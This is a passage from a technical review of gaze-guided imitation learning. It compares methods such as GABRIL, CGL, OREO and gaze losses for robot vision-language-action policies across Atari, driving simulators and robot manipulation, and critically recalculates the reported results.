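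The premise about invertibility fails more seriously. A driver may look at the same traffic light when it is red and when it is green, so two scenes that require different actions can have the same gaze map. A policy that satisfied the premise would have to treat both scenes alike. The researchers acknowledge this problem too. They note that an encoder that kept only the information in gaze would be robust but play badly, as would a policy that always gives the same action. They therefore want features that contain more information than gaze does, and accept that φ "will not be invertible in practice".

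GABRIL's φ cannot be invertible, because averaging over features gives the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same value, and taking absolute values discards the signs. A network can therefore match the gaze map perfectly and still encode the misleading number in the features at the places the person looked at, since each cell of the last layer draws on a patch of the image around it. The proof does not cover the method as built, so the support for GABRIL comes from the experiments.

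### The Atari experiment

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games, about 77 minutes per game. A GP3 HD eye tracker sat under a 23.8-inch monitor, 65 cm from the player. The games ran at 10 to 20 frames a second, at a speed that suited the player, and unlike in Atari-HEAD, they did not pause at every frame.

The researchers told players to look only at the monitor and discarded episodes in which a player got distracted or played worse than the best reinforcement-learning policies. This filtering favors the premise about gaze, and the discarded episodes took human time that the 1,160 minutes may not include.

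GABRIL trained every method separately on ordinary screens and on screens showing the previous action. Each result averages eight separately trained policies, each played with 100 random seeds. The averages therefore account for chance variation in training as well as in play, unlike CGL's original scores.

GABRIL scored 13.0% above plain cloning on average in the ordinary games and 27.1% above it with the overlay. The median gains are 8.8% and 21.5%. Without DemonAttack, the average for the ordinary games falls to 10.2%. With the overlay, four games have gains of around 60%, so no single game dominates the average.

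The abstract gives a much larger figure for GABRIL's improvement over cloning, "around 179% more than the same number for other baselines". This figure compares one method's gain with another's and is not a rise in game score. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but the figure matches the average of two ratios, 22.7/13.0 and 32.7/17.9, which is 1.79. Each ratio divides the gain of GABRIL combined with gaze-modulated dropout (GMD) by the gain of the best rival. GMD is an earlier technique that randomly switches off network units, more often far from the gaze. If this is the calculation used, the combination's gain is 1.79 times the rival's, or 79% more. GABRIL alone ties with its best rival in the ordinary games and gains about 1.5 times as much with the overlay.

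### How much of the gain is less confusion

The paper does not report the drop in score under confounding, but it can be calculated from the paper's score tables. The games below are ordered from the largest reduction in the drop to the largest increase. A negative drop means the score rose when the researchers added the overlay.

| Game | Cloning's drop | GABRIL's drop | GABRIL's gain, no overlay | GABRIL's gain, overlay |
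|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 40% | 15% | 14% | 62% |
| Breakout | 26% | 4% | 21% | 58% |
| Qbert | 58% | 37% | 8% | 62% |
| Asterix | 20% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 27% | 18% | 2% | 14% |
| ChopperCommand | 25% | 17% | 9% | 22% |
| Assault | 26% | 19% | −3% | 6% |
| Enduro | 9% | 3% | −1% | 5% |
| Seaquest | 20% | 16% | 33% | 40% |
| DemonAttack | 64% | 61% | 53% | 66% |
| Freeway | 1% | −1% | 1% | 3% |
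| RoadRunner | 30% | 28% | −3% | 0% |
| Alien | 28% | 27% | 13% | 15% |
| Phoenix | 43% | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| UpNDown | 25% | 32% | 11% | 0% |
| **Mean** | **29.6%** | **21.6%** | **13.0%** | **27.1%** |

GABRIL lost a smaller share of its score than cloning did in 13 of the 15 games. If gaze made no difference and each game were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. So gaze probably does reduce the loss, but only modestly, by an average of 8 percentage points and a median of 6. Four games (Frostbite, Breakout, Qbert and Asterix) account for nearly three quarters of the total reduction. Even with gaze, the planted number, which no player needed, lowered the policies' scores by more than a fifth on average.

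The table also shows how much of the advantage with the overlay comes from better play. For any game,

1 + gain with overlay = (1 + gain without overlay) × (share of score GABRIL keeps ÷ share cloning keeps)

In Qbert this is 1.08 × 1.51 = 1.62. Gaze made little difference on ordinary screens, and most of the 62% gain comes from losing less to the overlay. DemonAttack has a similar total, 1.53 × 1.08 = 1.66, but most of its gain comes from better play on ordinary screens. The average over all 15 games is 1.12 × 1.12 = 1.25, using a geometric mean because the factors multiply. GABRIL's advantage with the overlay therefore comes about equally from better play in general and from losing less to the overlay.

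### Earlier gaze methods on the same recordings

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also retrained several earlier methods. AGIL feeds the network a second image masked by gaze, and ViSaRL adds the gaze map to the image as an extra channel. GRIL trains one network to predict both the action and the gaze point. A contrastive method trains on copies of each image in which either the looked-at regions or the rest is blurred. OREO uses no gaze.

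| Method | Gain, no overlay | Gain, overlay | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | – | – | 29.6% |
| ViSaRL | −11.8% | −1.4% | 21.7% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% | 26.3% |
| Contrastive | 1.3% | 0.6% | 30.0% |
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% | 30.4% |
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% | 25.1% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% | 24.6% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 21.6% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31.0% |
| GMD + GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% | 22.5% |
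| OREO + GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 24.2% |

ViSaRL's drop is as small as GABRIL's, but it plays worse than plain cloning in both versions of the games.

CGL's result is the most surprising. Saran and colleagues had reported that CGL gained an average of 95% and 86% on ordinary screens and 571% with the overlay, and that the overlay lowered its score less than cloning's. Here CGL gained about 1% and lost slightly more of its score to the overlay than cloning did. With the overlay, it scored below cloning in eight of 15 games, and its average gain would be negative without its 38% gain in Qbert.

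The choice of games explains some of this, because the new set leaves out Montezuma's Revenge and Hero, which produced much of CGL's original average gains. But on the 11 games that appear in both studies, CGL's gain on ordinary screens originally averaged 45% with 15 minutes of data and 70% with 300 minutes, compared with 2% on the new recordings. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the rest, because the new set's 77 minutes per game lies between the two amounts with which CGL did well.

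A stronger baseline probably matters more. Saran and colleagues gave plain cloning one frame, and it scored about 2 points in Breakout, so a rise to 3.7 was a 68% gain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate and the number of stacked frames, and their cloning scored 6.8. They recorded new data because cloning had performed poorly on Atari-HEAD in early trials, and they suggest that the players in that dataset may have played suboptimally. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that those players matched or beat world records in eight games, though people who can pause the game may play in a way that is harder to copy.

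Tuning and scoring could also have inflated the original gains. If Saran and colleagues picked the best of their seven gaze-loss strengths by game score, luck alone would raise the result, since the best of seven equally good policies scores on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the standard deviation across eight cloning runs per game was between 2% and 12% of the average score in seven games (excluding Pong, whose scores can be negative). If the spread was similar for Saran and colleagues, picking the best of seven would raise the score by about 2% to 16%. That would matter for a method that appears to win in nearly every game, but it is too small to produce gains of 45% or 70% by itself.

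The gaze maps differ as well. The original CGL used maps from a prediction network, which smooths out tracker error and random variation in single glances. Recorded gaze is noisier, and GABRIL combines several frames to compensate. The paper does not specify which maps CGL received in the new comparison. Researchers could settle much of this by training CGL eight times per game on the Atari-HEAD recordings, with predicted maps and then with recorded ones. Until then, the new comparison is the better evidence of what CGL adds to a well-tuned policy, because it repeats the training and also tunes the baseline.

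### Hiding objects at random

OREO (Object-aware REgularizatiOn) tries to prevent causal confusion without extra input from people. It first trains a network to compress each game screen into a grid of codes from a list of 512, and to redraw the screen from those codes. Parts of the screen that look alike tend to get the same or similar codes, as the two paddles do in Pong and the carrots do in Gopher.

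OREO then trains the policy. For each screen, it selects each code with 50% probability and blanks out every place that has a selected code. Dropout, a standard training technique, blanks out units individually, so parts of an object usually stay visible. If an object covers four places, blanking each one independently with 50% probability hides the whole object only one time in 16, while OREO hides it half the time if the four places share a code. A policy that relies only on the previous-action number will therefore often have to choose an action without it.

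On 27 Atari games with the overlay, OREO raised the average score from 73.2% to 105.6% of the human level, on a scale where random play scores zero. The median rose less, from 44.1% to 51.2%. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement-learning program. Training took six hours instead of three because of the extra network. With only five demonstrations, OREO no longer outperformed simpler forms of dropout.

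OREO cannot tell which object is the misleading one. In the cup and bowl example, it would hide each object equally often and the policy would learn to rely on both equally, so moving the bowl would still pull the arm off target. Its inventors say that OREO does not work out causes and effects, and that it aims to make the policy attend to every object.

In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' ordinary games, OREO gained 13.0%, the same as GABRIL, without an eye tracker, so gaze improved ordinary play no more than hiding objects at random did. The two methods' results differed once the overlay was added. OREO's gain fell to 11.3%, and its score dropped by 31.0%, slightly more than plain cloning's. This is odd for a method designed to prevent causal confusion, and it suggests that most of OREO's benefit here came from better play rather than from preventing that confusion.

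Adding GABRIL's gaze loss to OREO cut the drop to 24.2%, a reduction nearly as large as the one from adding gaze to plain cloning. The combination gained 21.9% on ordinary screens, well above either method alone, but its 29.3% with the overlay was barely above GABRIL's 27.1%. Combining GABRIL with GMD gave the highest averages both with and without the overlay, though GMD also requires gaze while the policy plays.

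### Using less gaze

Many existing demonstration datasets have no gaze recordings, so it would help if a small amount of gaze data were enough. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained GABRIL on all their demonstrations of DemonAttack and Seaquest but applied the gaze loss to only some of them. They report reasonable performance with 20% of the gaze data, or about 15 minutes of eye tracking at the average of 77 minutes per game.

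These two games had GABRIL's largest gains on ordinary screens, 53% and 33%, and in both the gaze loss barely changed the drop under confounding. The result is therefore mainly evidence that a little gaze data can improve play in games where gaze already helps a lot. It is little evidence of whether 20% would protect a policy in a game like Qbert. The plots also divide the standard deviations by five for readability, so the results vary much more than the shaded bands suggest.

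### When the previous action is not on the screen

De Haan and colleagues drew the previous action as a number to stand in for traces of past actions that a policy might find elsewhere, such as in its memory. A gaze map can exclude the number, but not a trace in the movement of something the player is watching.

In the copycat problem, a policy predicts the next action from the previous one. In Pong, for example, a player watches the ball and the paddle, and a policy that receives several frames can work out the last action from how far the paddle has moved. GABRIL encourages attention to the paddle, so it does not prevent this. Removing the paddle would be worse, because the player needs to see it. Wen and colleagues knew that the previous action was the misleading cue, so they trained the network to discard information about it.

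Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave the use of gaze against such cues to future work. Guo and colleagues reviewed the wider field in November 2026. They find that each known form of causal confusion has needed either its own remedy or burdensome questions to an expert during training, and that nobody has shown that a remedy for one form works on another.

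## Gaze recorded from drivers and drone pilots

An Atari player and the policy that copies them see the same small picture. A driver, however, turns their head, checks mirrors and looks at the dashboard, while the policy usually receives images from cameras fixed to the car. To use the driver's gaze, researchers have to work out where in the camera image the driver was looking. They also have to assume that the glance was related to what the driver did next, and how safe this assumption is depends partly on how they collected the gaze data.

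### In a car, in a laboratory and in a simulator

For *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017), Palazzi, Abati and colleagues recorded eight people driving real cars in towns, in the countryside and on highways. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses while a camera on the roof filmed the road. For each frame, a program matched landmarks between the glasses' view and the roof camera's view, then transferred the gaze point to the roof camera's image. The dataset, DR(eye)VE, has 555,000 frames, or about six hours of video.

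This gaze was recorded from the driver on a real road, so it is the most direct evidence of what guided the driving. But the roof camera does not film the mirrors or the dashboard, so glances at them cannot be placed correctly in its image. Each map also shows only one person's habits, because no two people can drive through the same moment of traffic. One driver supplies only a handful of gaze points per frame, as *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023) points out, so each map combines a full second of gaze.

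The Berkeley DeepDrive Attention dataset (BDD-A) contains the gaze of people who watched recorded drives in a laboratory. Several people can watch the same clip, and averaging their gaze evens out individual habits. But the viewers are not driving, and the driver may have looked elsewhere, so the recorded gaze shows what the viewers found important rather than what led to the driver's actions. Palazzi and colleagues also object to laboratory recordings in general, because factors such as the distance to the monitor affect where people look and because the mental load is lower than on the road.

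In a simulator, gaze and action come from the same person again. *DReyeVR* (Silvera, Biswas and Admoni, 2022) adapts CARLA, an open-source simulator for self-driving research, for human drivers wearing a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. It adds mirrors, engine sounds and road signs that give directions. The equipment costs under $5,000, compared with about $300,000 for a simulator that projects the scene around a real car cab. The software identifies the exact point in the virtual world that the driver is looking at and can replay a drive from any camera position.

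The driver is in no danger, though, and feels no acceleration. Silvera and colleagues give DReyeVR 9 out of 15 on a published scale of realism. *TRAVERSE* (2024), which presents a competing simulator, criticizes DReyeVR for a low frame rate that makes the car hard to control and makes some users feel unwell. Trackers mounted at a screen avoid the headset, but *CoCAtt* (2021), which used one and also ran in CARLA, had to exclude anyone who wears glasses to drive.

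### Gaze-modulated dropout

Ordinary dropout is equally likely to switch off a network unit anywhere in the image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, made the probability depend on gaze. If *g* is the value of the gaze map at some place, from 0 to 1, a unit there stays on with probability

1 − 0.7 × (1 − *g*)

During training, a unit at the center of the gaze always stays on, one where *g* is 0.5 stays on 65% of the time, and one far from the gaze stays on 30% of the time. When the trained policy drives, the network keeps all units on and multiplies their outputs by these probabilities. The policy therefore needs a gaze map at every moment, which a second network, trained on about 3,500 images, predicts.

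Chen and colleagues used data from a highway simulator with an eye tracker at the screen. They trained on two tracks and tested on those and three new ones. Gaze made little difference to the steering error on the familiar tracks. On the new tracks, predicted gaze lowered the error by 23.5% compared with ordinary dropout, and real gaze lowered it by 28.3%. When driving on unfamiliar track, the policy with gaze went 0.61 km between infractions in traffic, up from 0.40 km, and 0.79 km without traffic, up from 0.48 km. The average gain was 58.5%. The policy also completed 88.9% of its overtaking maneuvers, up from 67.6%.

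Drivers mostly look at the middle of the scene, so Chen and colleagues also tried replacing gaze with a fixed spot in the center of the image. On the new tracks, this spot's correlation with real gaze was 0.73 to 0.80, not far below the 0.81 to 0.85 for predicted gaze maps. Predicted gaze still gave a lower steering error. But the researchers report no driving test with the fixed spot, so some of the 58.5% may come from giving less weight to the edges of the image.

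### Blurring what the driver did or did not look at

*Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024) used DReyeVR to correct an existing policy called Learning by Cheating (LBC). LBC's developers first trained a teacher that was given a perfect overhead map of the traffic, then trained a second policy to copy the teacher from camera images alone. This second policy sometimes runs red lights, stops at one and never sets off again, or sets off while the light is red because the opposing traffic has started to move.

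To find out what the policy relied on, Biswas and colleagues blurred one part of the image at a time and measured how much the output changed. In one scene, with the car waiting at a red light, most of the effect came from places that should not matter, such as the base of the traffic light. Their training method uses the same blurring:

1. Take the original images *x* from a moment of human driving.
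2. Make a copy *x*⁺ in which everything the driver did not look at is blurry.
3. Make a copy *x*⁻ in which everything the driver did look at is blurry.
4. Run all three through the network and measure how far apart their internal features are.

The triplet loss is

max(distance(*x*, *x*⁺) − distance(*x*, *x*⁻) + α, 0)

The loss pulls the original toward the copy that keeps the attended parts sharp and pushes it away from the other copy, until its distance to the second copy exceeds its distance to the first by the margin α. If α is 1 and the distances to the first and second copies are 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.7 and training continues to widen the gap. At 0.2 and 1.4, the loss is zero.

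The loss is also zero at 0.9 and 2.0, although blurring the unattended parts still changes the features a lot. Biswas and colleagues write that their method makes the policy independent of things the driver did not look at, but the loss only requires the policy to depend on them less than on the attended parts. A policy can keep using a misleading cue if it also becomes sensitive enough to the traffic light. Unlike CGL and GABRIL, the method does not depend on a particular kind of network layer, so it could work on a policy that receives a list of objects, by hiding the ones the driver ignored.

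Seven licensed drivers each drove one practice route and were due to drive four more. Three had to stop early because of motion sickness, and recording errors spoiled four routes. That left 17 of the 28 planned routes, or about 70 minutes. The gaze map for each moment combines the points where the driver's eyes rested over the previous 15 seconds. The simulator stores each point as a place in the virtual world, so a traffic light stays marked correctly as the car approaches, but a pedestrian may walk away from the marked place within those 15 seconds.

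The researchers tested the policies on 36 routes in six virtual towns, two of which were new to the policies. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction, so the maximum is 100. The researchers also measured overlap, which is the area that both the driver and the policy attended to divided by the area that either attended to.

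| Data for further training | Losses | Driving score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives | Gaze | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives | Driving and gaze | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and automatic drives | Driving | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and automatic drives | Driving and gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Automatic drives, artificial gaze | Driving and gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

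Adding the gaze loss raised the score by 23%, from 7.81 to 9.61, with the same training data. The rest of the improvement over the original score of 7.01 came from further training on the combined recordings. All of these scores are very low, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that better policies than LBC already existed. They report one score per policy with no measure of spread, and do not say whether failures at traffic lights became less common.

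The policy trained on gaze alone matched human attention best but could hardly drive. The policy that drove best got its gaze from a simple program, and it matched human attention no better than the original policy. The program picks an object, stays on it for a while and then moves on, usually to the most important object in view. It ranks a vehicle ahead first, then pedestrians, stop signs, traffic lights, the point where the road meets the horizon and oncoming vehicles.

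Biswas and colleagues conclude that artificial gaze is a cleaner signal than human gaze. That may be right, but they did not train a policy on the same automatic drives without the gaze loss, so the two conditions also differ in their driving data. If the result holds, a short list of things that matter on the road is at least as useful as 70 minutes of eye tracking. The program reads the position and type of every object directly from the simulator, whereas on real video the objects must first be found. Gong and colleagues later used a vision-language model to find them.

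### Predicting where a drone pilot looks

In *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*, Thakur, Sunbeam and colleagues (2023) train one network to predict both the pilot's action and gaze point. Their method, GRIL (Gaze Regularized Imitation Learning), trains on the sum of the two prediction errors. Both predictions use the same image-processing layers, so these layers have to represent whatever the pilot looks at. After training, the policy needs neither an eye tracker nor a gaze predictor.

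This is a looser constraint than GABRIL's, because the action output does not have to use the features that predict gaze. In an Atari game that shows the previous action as a number on the screen, the gaze output could learn to find the ball while the action output relies on the number.

In this task, a simulated quadrotor drone has to find a vehicle in a realistic landscape and fly to it. Thakur and colleagues report that GRIL outperformed several other gaze methods and coped with situations missing from the training data, such as a moving target. However, according to the project page, plain cloning and CGL also often found and followed the moving target, so gaze does not explain that ability.

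Predicting attention also helped in drone racing. *Visual Attention Prediction Improves Performance of Autonomous Drone Racing Agents* (2022) describes a network trained on the gaze of 18 pilots to predict attention, and a controller that used its predictions. In a simulator, the controller completed a difficult course in 88% of attempts, compared with 61% for a controller that received the camera image. The attention network has to run during the flight. Gaze may be unusually useful in racing because pilots look where they are about to steer, so their gaze indicates their next action as well as what matters in the scene.

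### GABRIL in CARLA

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL on driving as well as on Atari. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, has 44 tasks. The researchers chose the ten that seemed most likely to lead to causal confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each. The 200 demonstrations last 71 minutes, an average of about 21 seconds each. Drivers used the same screen and eye tracker as the Atari players. The researchers kept only drives that reached the end without a collision. The policy's camera covers 60 degrees in front of the car.

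The researchers trained one policy per method and tested each on 40 routes from the dataset, with a new random seed, and on unseen routes with different weather and lighting. The scores are again driving scores out of 100, but they are not comparable with those of Biswas and colleagues because the routes differ.

| Method | Seen routes | Unseen routes | Gain, seen | Gain, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
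| CGL | 37.1 | 11.6 | −12.6 | −5.4 |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 46.4 | 14.2 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| ViSaRL | 48.8 | 13.4 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| GRIL | 49.6 | 25.3 | −0.1 | +8.2 |
| Plain cloning | 49.7 | 17.0 | – | – |
| AGIL | 52.7 | 25.4 | +3.1 | +8.4 |
| Contrastive (Biswas) | 54.4 | 18.0 | +4.7 | +1.0 |
| Dropout + GABRIL | 56.5 | 18.9 | +6.9 | +1.9 |
| GABRIL | 57.9 | 25.6 | +8.2 | +8.5 |

The paper reports GABRIL's gains over behavior cloning as 8.2% on seen routes and 8.5% on unseen ones, but these are points on a 100-point scale. Relative to behavior cloning's score, the gains are 17% and 50%.

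The abstract's figure of 76% measures something else. On seen routes, GABRIL gained 8.22 points over cloning and the next best earlier method, the contrastive one, gained 4.67. The ratio is 1.76, so GABRIL's *gain* was 76% larger. It does not mean that GABRIL drove 76% better than anything. The same calculation on unseen routes, where AGIL is the next best, gives an advantage of about 1%. (For Atari, the abstract's 179% seems to be the ratio itself, so the two percentages do not even follow the same convention.)

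With only one policy per method, chance could explain much of this ranking. If scores on single routes had a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible when some drives end early and others are nearly perfect, the difference between two averages over 40 routes would have a standard error of about 8 points. That is as large as GABRIL's gain, although testing the policies on identical routes would reduce the standard error. The Atari test is much stronger evidence because it used eight policies per game.

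Gaze-modulated dropout did worse than plain cloning here, though it worked on the highway and in Atari. AGIL did well even though it also needs predicted gaze when it drives, so errors in predicting gaze, the obvious explanation, may not be the cause.

None of these driving and drone experiments added a misleading cue, so their results can't be used to compare how much performance drops under confounding. The evidence on causal confusion consists of examples. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show a left turn in which the cloned policy attends to traffic lights for other lanes at the side of the junction, while GABRIL's policy attends to the light ahead and the oncoming cars.

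### What drivers see without looking, and look at without needing

Drivers in the DR(eye)VE recordings looked mostly at the point where the road meets the horizon, and the faster they drove, the less their eyes strayed from it. They often did not look directly at road signs, oncoming cars or pedestrians on the sidewalk. Palazzi and colleagues attribute this to peripheral vision, since most things a driver needs to know about first appear near that point and the driver can track them from the corner of the eye as they come closer.

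A gaze map can therefore omit a pedestrian whom the driver has noticed and is ready to brake for. The contrastive method would then blur that pedestrian in the copy meant to keep everything important. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for things drivers monitor only with peripheral vision, though they consider this less likely than a mix of direct and peripheral looking.

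Gaze is more informative when it leaves its usual place, but it is also harder to interpret. In about 20% of the DR(eye)VE frames, gaze differed greatly from the average for that recording. Human reviewers sorted these frames into four groups: the driver was about to do something, such as turn or overtake; the driver was looking at something irrelevant, such as an advertisement; the driver was looking at a sign that only someone unfamiliar with the road would need to read; or the measurement was wrong. A training loss that uses raw gaze does not distinguish between these groups.

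Some glances help the driver but not the policy. In DReyeVR, drivers found their way by reading direction signs. LBC receives its next waypoint as an input, so it doesn't need the signs, but the gaze loss still marks them as important. Mirror checks cause a similar mismatch. A driver who looks in the mirror and stays in lane has probably seen a car coming up behind, but a policy with only forward cameras cannot see that car, wherever it is trained to look. The gaze data shows only that the driver checked the mirror, and finding out what they saw would require asking them.

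## Gaze recorded from people operating robots

Many robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot's arms by remote control. If the operator watches through the robot's cameras, an eye tracker can record gaze directly on the images that the policy will receive. Researchers then don't have to match a glance at the real world to a point in a camera image, as they do with drivers.

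Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi made early use of operators' gaze in *Using Human Gaze to Improve Robustness Against Irrelevant Objects in Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2020). They recorded an operator's gaze, trained a network to predict it, and gave the policy only the part of the image around the predicted gaze point. Irrelevant objects elsewhere on the table had little influence because they were mostly outside that part of the image. Kim and colleagues (2021) later had a robot thread a needle using a high-resolution crop around the gaze point. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) presents a more recent robot that imitates the operator's head, neck and eye movements and processes the image in most detail where the operator looks.

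Cropping carries the same risk as in Atari, since it also removes things that people monitor with their peripheral vision. Most work from 2026 keeps the whole image and uses gaze to guide vision-language-action (VLA) policies. These policies start from a model trained on large amounts of images and text, and learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

### A gaze loss without an eye tracker

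Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, added a gaze loss to π0, a VLA policy. The abstract describes the training signal as human gaze, but the main experiments used synthetic gaze from GLC, a network that predicts where people look in first-person video.

The policy divides each camera image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. Inside the network, the instruction "attends" to the patches in different shares, which add up to 1. Pani and Yang add up the predicted gaze within each patch to get a second set of shares. The training loss includes the same KL divergence as CGL, multiplied by a weight λ. This divergence grows when patches with predicted gaze get too little attention. The policy needs no gaze data after training.

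This constraint is fairly loose because it acts only on the instruction's attention in one layer. The part of π0 that produces movements can attend to any patch directly, so it can still use an object that gets little or no attention from the instruction. After training, the ten patches with the most attention contained 51% of the predicted gaze, up from 19%.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the gaze loss raised average success from 82.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. On LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot has to pick up a bowl from one of ten places, success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. Two of the ten places account for 8.0 of those 9.6 points. Success rose from 50% to 100% with the bowl next to the plate, and from 70% to 100% with the bowl on a cabinet. It fell by 7 to 9 points with the bowl in two other places.

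Pani and Yang also tried blurring the parts of the image away from the predicted gaze, which is closer to what Kim did. The success rate fell to 78.5%, below that of the policy without gaze. They suggest that the blur removed useful context, such as the shape of the table.

Their three tasks on a physical robot showed gains of 8 to 12 points. (In the appendix they still write that they have not tried the method on a physical robot, presumably a leftover from an earlier draft.)

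### GazeAct: gaze from 20 operators

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the synthetic gaze with recorded gaze. Twenty people demonstrated each of 40 tasks 15 times, producing 12,000 demonstrations that average 30 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. An earlier dataset from Kim's group has 224,210 recordings, but they average only 2.4 seconds and the gaze covers only one view.

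The operators controlled ALOHA, a two-armed robot, by moving a pair of "leader" arms whose movements it copies. They watched the robot's camera feeds on a screen with a built-in eye tracker, which recorded their gaze 300 times a second. They didn't have to wear a headset, but the tracker needed a five-point calibration for each participant and shift.

The screen showed one camera at a time, and operators could switch between a camera above the table and one on each wrist. The policy receives all three views at once, so Pani and colleagues had to find the matching point in the two views that the operator was not watching:

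1. Take the gaze point (*u*, *v*) and the distance *Z* from the camera to the surface there. The point in space is *P* = *Z K*₁⁻¹(*u*, *v*, 1), where *K*₁ describes the first camera's lens and sensor.
2. Rotate and shift *P* into the second camera's coordinates, using the known positions of both cameras.
3. Multiply by the second camera's *K*₂ and divide by the new distance to get a point in its image.
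4. Search around that point for visual details that match those around the original gaze point, and correct the position.
5. If the distance is missing, the point lies outside the second image or the views overlap too little, put the gaze in the center of the image instead.

An annotator marked the correct points in 300 frames. The average error was 2.57 patches with geometry alone and 1.36 after the correction. On a 16 × 16 grid, 1.36 patches is about a twelfth of the image's width, which is accurate enough to mark a cup but perhaps not its handle.

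The transfer worked for 71% of targets in the right wrist camera and 79% in the left. When it failed, the target was a blob in the center of the image, regardless of where the operator looked. In a separate test, using central targets throughout gave worse results than using no gaze loss. Skipping the loss whenever the transfer fails might therefore work better, but the paper reports no test of this.

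Pani and colleagues used the same loss as in the earlier paper, mainly on π0.5, the successor to π0. They tested each policy 100 times on each of 18 tasks. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and the gains on individual tasks ranged from 3 points for hammering a nail to 25 points for putting a cup on a plate. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages (45.8% to 50.4% and 56.3% to 60.8%) do not overlap, but they reflect only chance variation between trials, not variation between training runs.

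The loss also raised the average success of OpenVLA, a different VLA policy, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks. On LIBERO-Spatial, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6% with gaze from people who watched recordings of the tasks. The 57.9% baseline is far below the 85.9% that Pani and Yang reported for the same benchmark after the same number of training steps, so the two studies' gains are hard to compare.

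### Recorded, predicted and artificial gaze

An attention loss might help simply by making a policy concentrate on something, so both papers also tried replacing the gaze with other targets. The simulation results below are for LIBERO-Spatial, and the robot results are averages over six of the GazeAct tasks.

| Target of the attention loss | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 85.9% | 59.5% |
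| Recorded operator gaze | – | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by GLC | 95.5% | 67.2% |
| GLC further trained on recorded gaze | 94.8% | – |
| Gaze predicted by DeepGaze | 86.3% | – |
| Center of the image | – | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 57.1% | 49.5% |

Human gaze easily beat the central and uniform targets, but these are weak baselines. Both did worse than no attention loss, because they pushed the policy to attend to places that have little to do with the task. DeepGaze, which predicts gaze from single images, barely changed the result.

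The most informative comparison is with GLC, the gaze predictor from the March paper. GLC learned from people's eye movements, although *GazeAct* calls it a "saliency estimator", which suggests a program that looks for bright or unusual things. The robot experiment therefore compares recorded human gaze with predicted human gaze. Predicted gaze beat the policy without gaze in all six tasks and gave 7.7 of the 14.0 points gained, so more than half of the gain was available without an eye tracker.

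Recorded gaze still added 6.3 points and was ahead in every task. In simulation, by contrast, using gaze recorded from people watching the videos as training targets did not improve GLC. This may be because these people were watching someone else's demonstration, while the GazeAct operators were deciding what to do next.

Neither paper compared human gaze with the obvious alternative of marking the objects named in the instruction. That comparison would be a stronger test of what human gaze adds, because Biswas and colleagues' best driving policy used artificial gaze that chose from a short list of important objects.

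The results depend a lot on the strength of the loss, λ. Both papers got their best results with λ = 0.001. With λ = 0.01, the average fell to 82.2% in simulation and 58.0% on the robot, about the same as without gaze. With λ = 10, it fell to 41.6% and 38.0%. Human gaze therefore seems to help when the loss is weak enough for the policy to deviate from it, but researchers may need to tune the strength for each new setting.

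### Gaze Prompts: a crosshair on the image

*Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) marks the gaze point with a small cyan crosshair on the image from the robot's head camera. During training, this is the operator's recorded gaze point. When the robot works alone, a small network predicts the point from the last three frames and the instruction. The policy, again π0, needs no changes to its design.

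Operators saw the view from the robot's head camera through a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. They recorded 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks, totaling 6.4 hours. Afterwards, the robot needs the gaze predictor but not the headset or tracker. The predictor takes about 4 milliseconds per step, compared with 70 for the policy.

Zhou and colleagues compared the crosshair with ordinary training and with Pani and Yang's loss, this time using recorded gaze. Each result comes from 50 trials of one trained policy:

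| Task | No gaze | Gaze loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named color | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack two cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| **Average** | **26.3%** | **33.3%** | **56.0%** |

The crosshair helped significantly in every task except folding the towel. A single policy trained on all six tasks succeeded 49.2% of the time with the crosshair, compared with 20.8% without gaze and 29.2% with the loss.

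The loss did worse than no gaze on the table and towel tasks. It had four successes against eight on the table task, which could easily be chance, and 10 against 21 on the towel task, which is harder to dismiss. Zhou and colleagues used the same loss strength as Pani and Yang without retuning it for their robot. Because the useful range is so narrow, their comparison may underestimate how well the loss can work.

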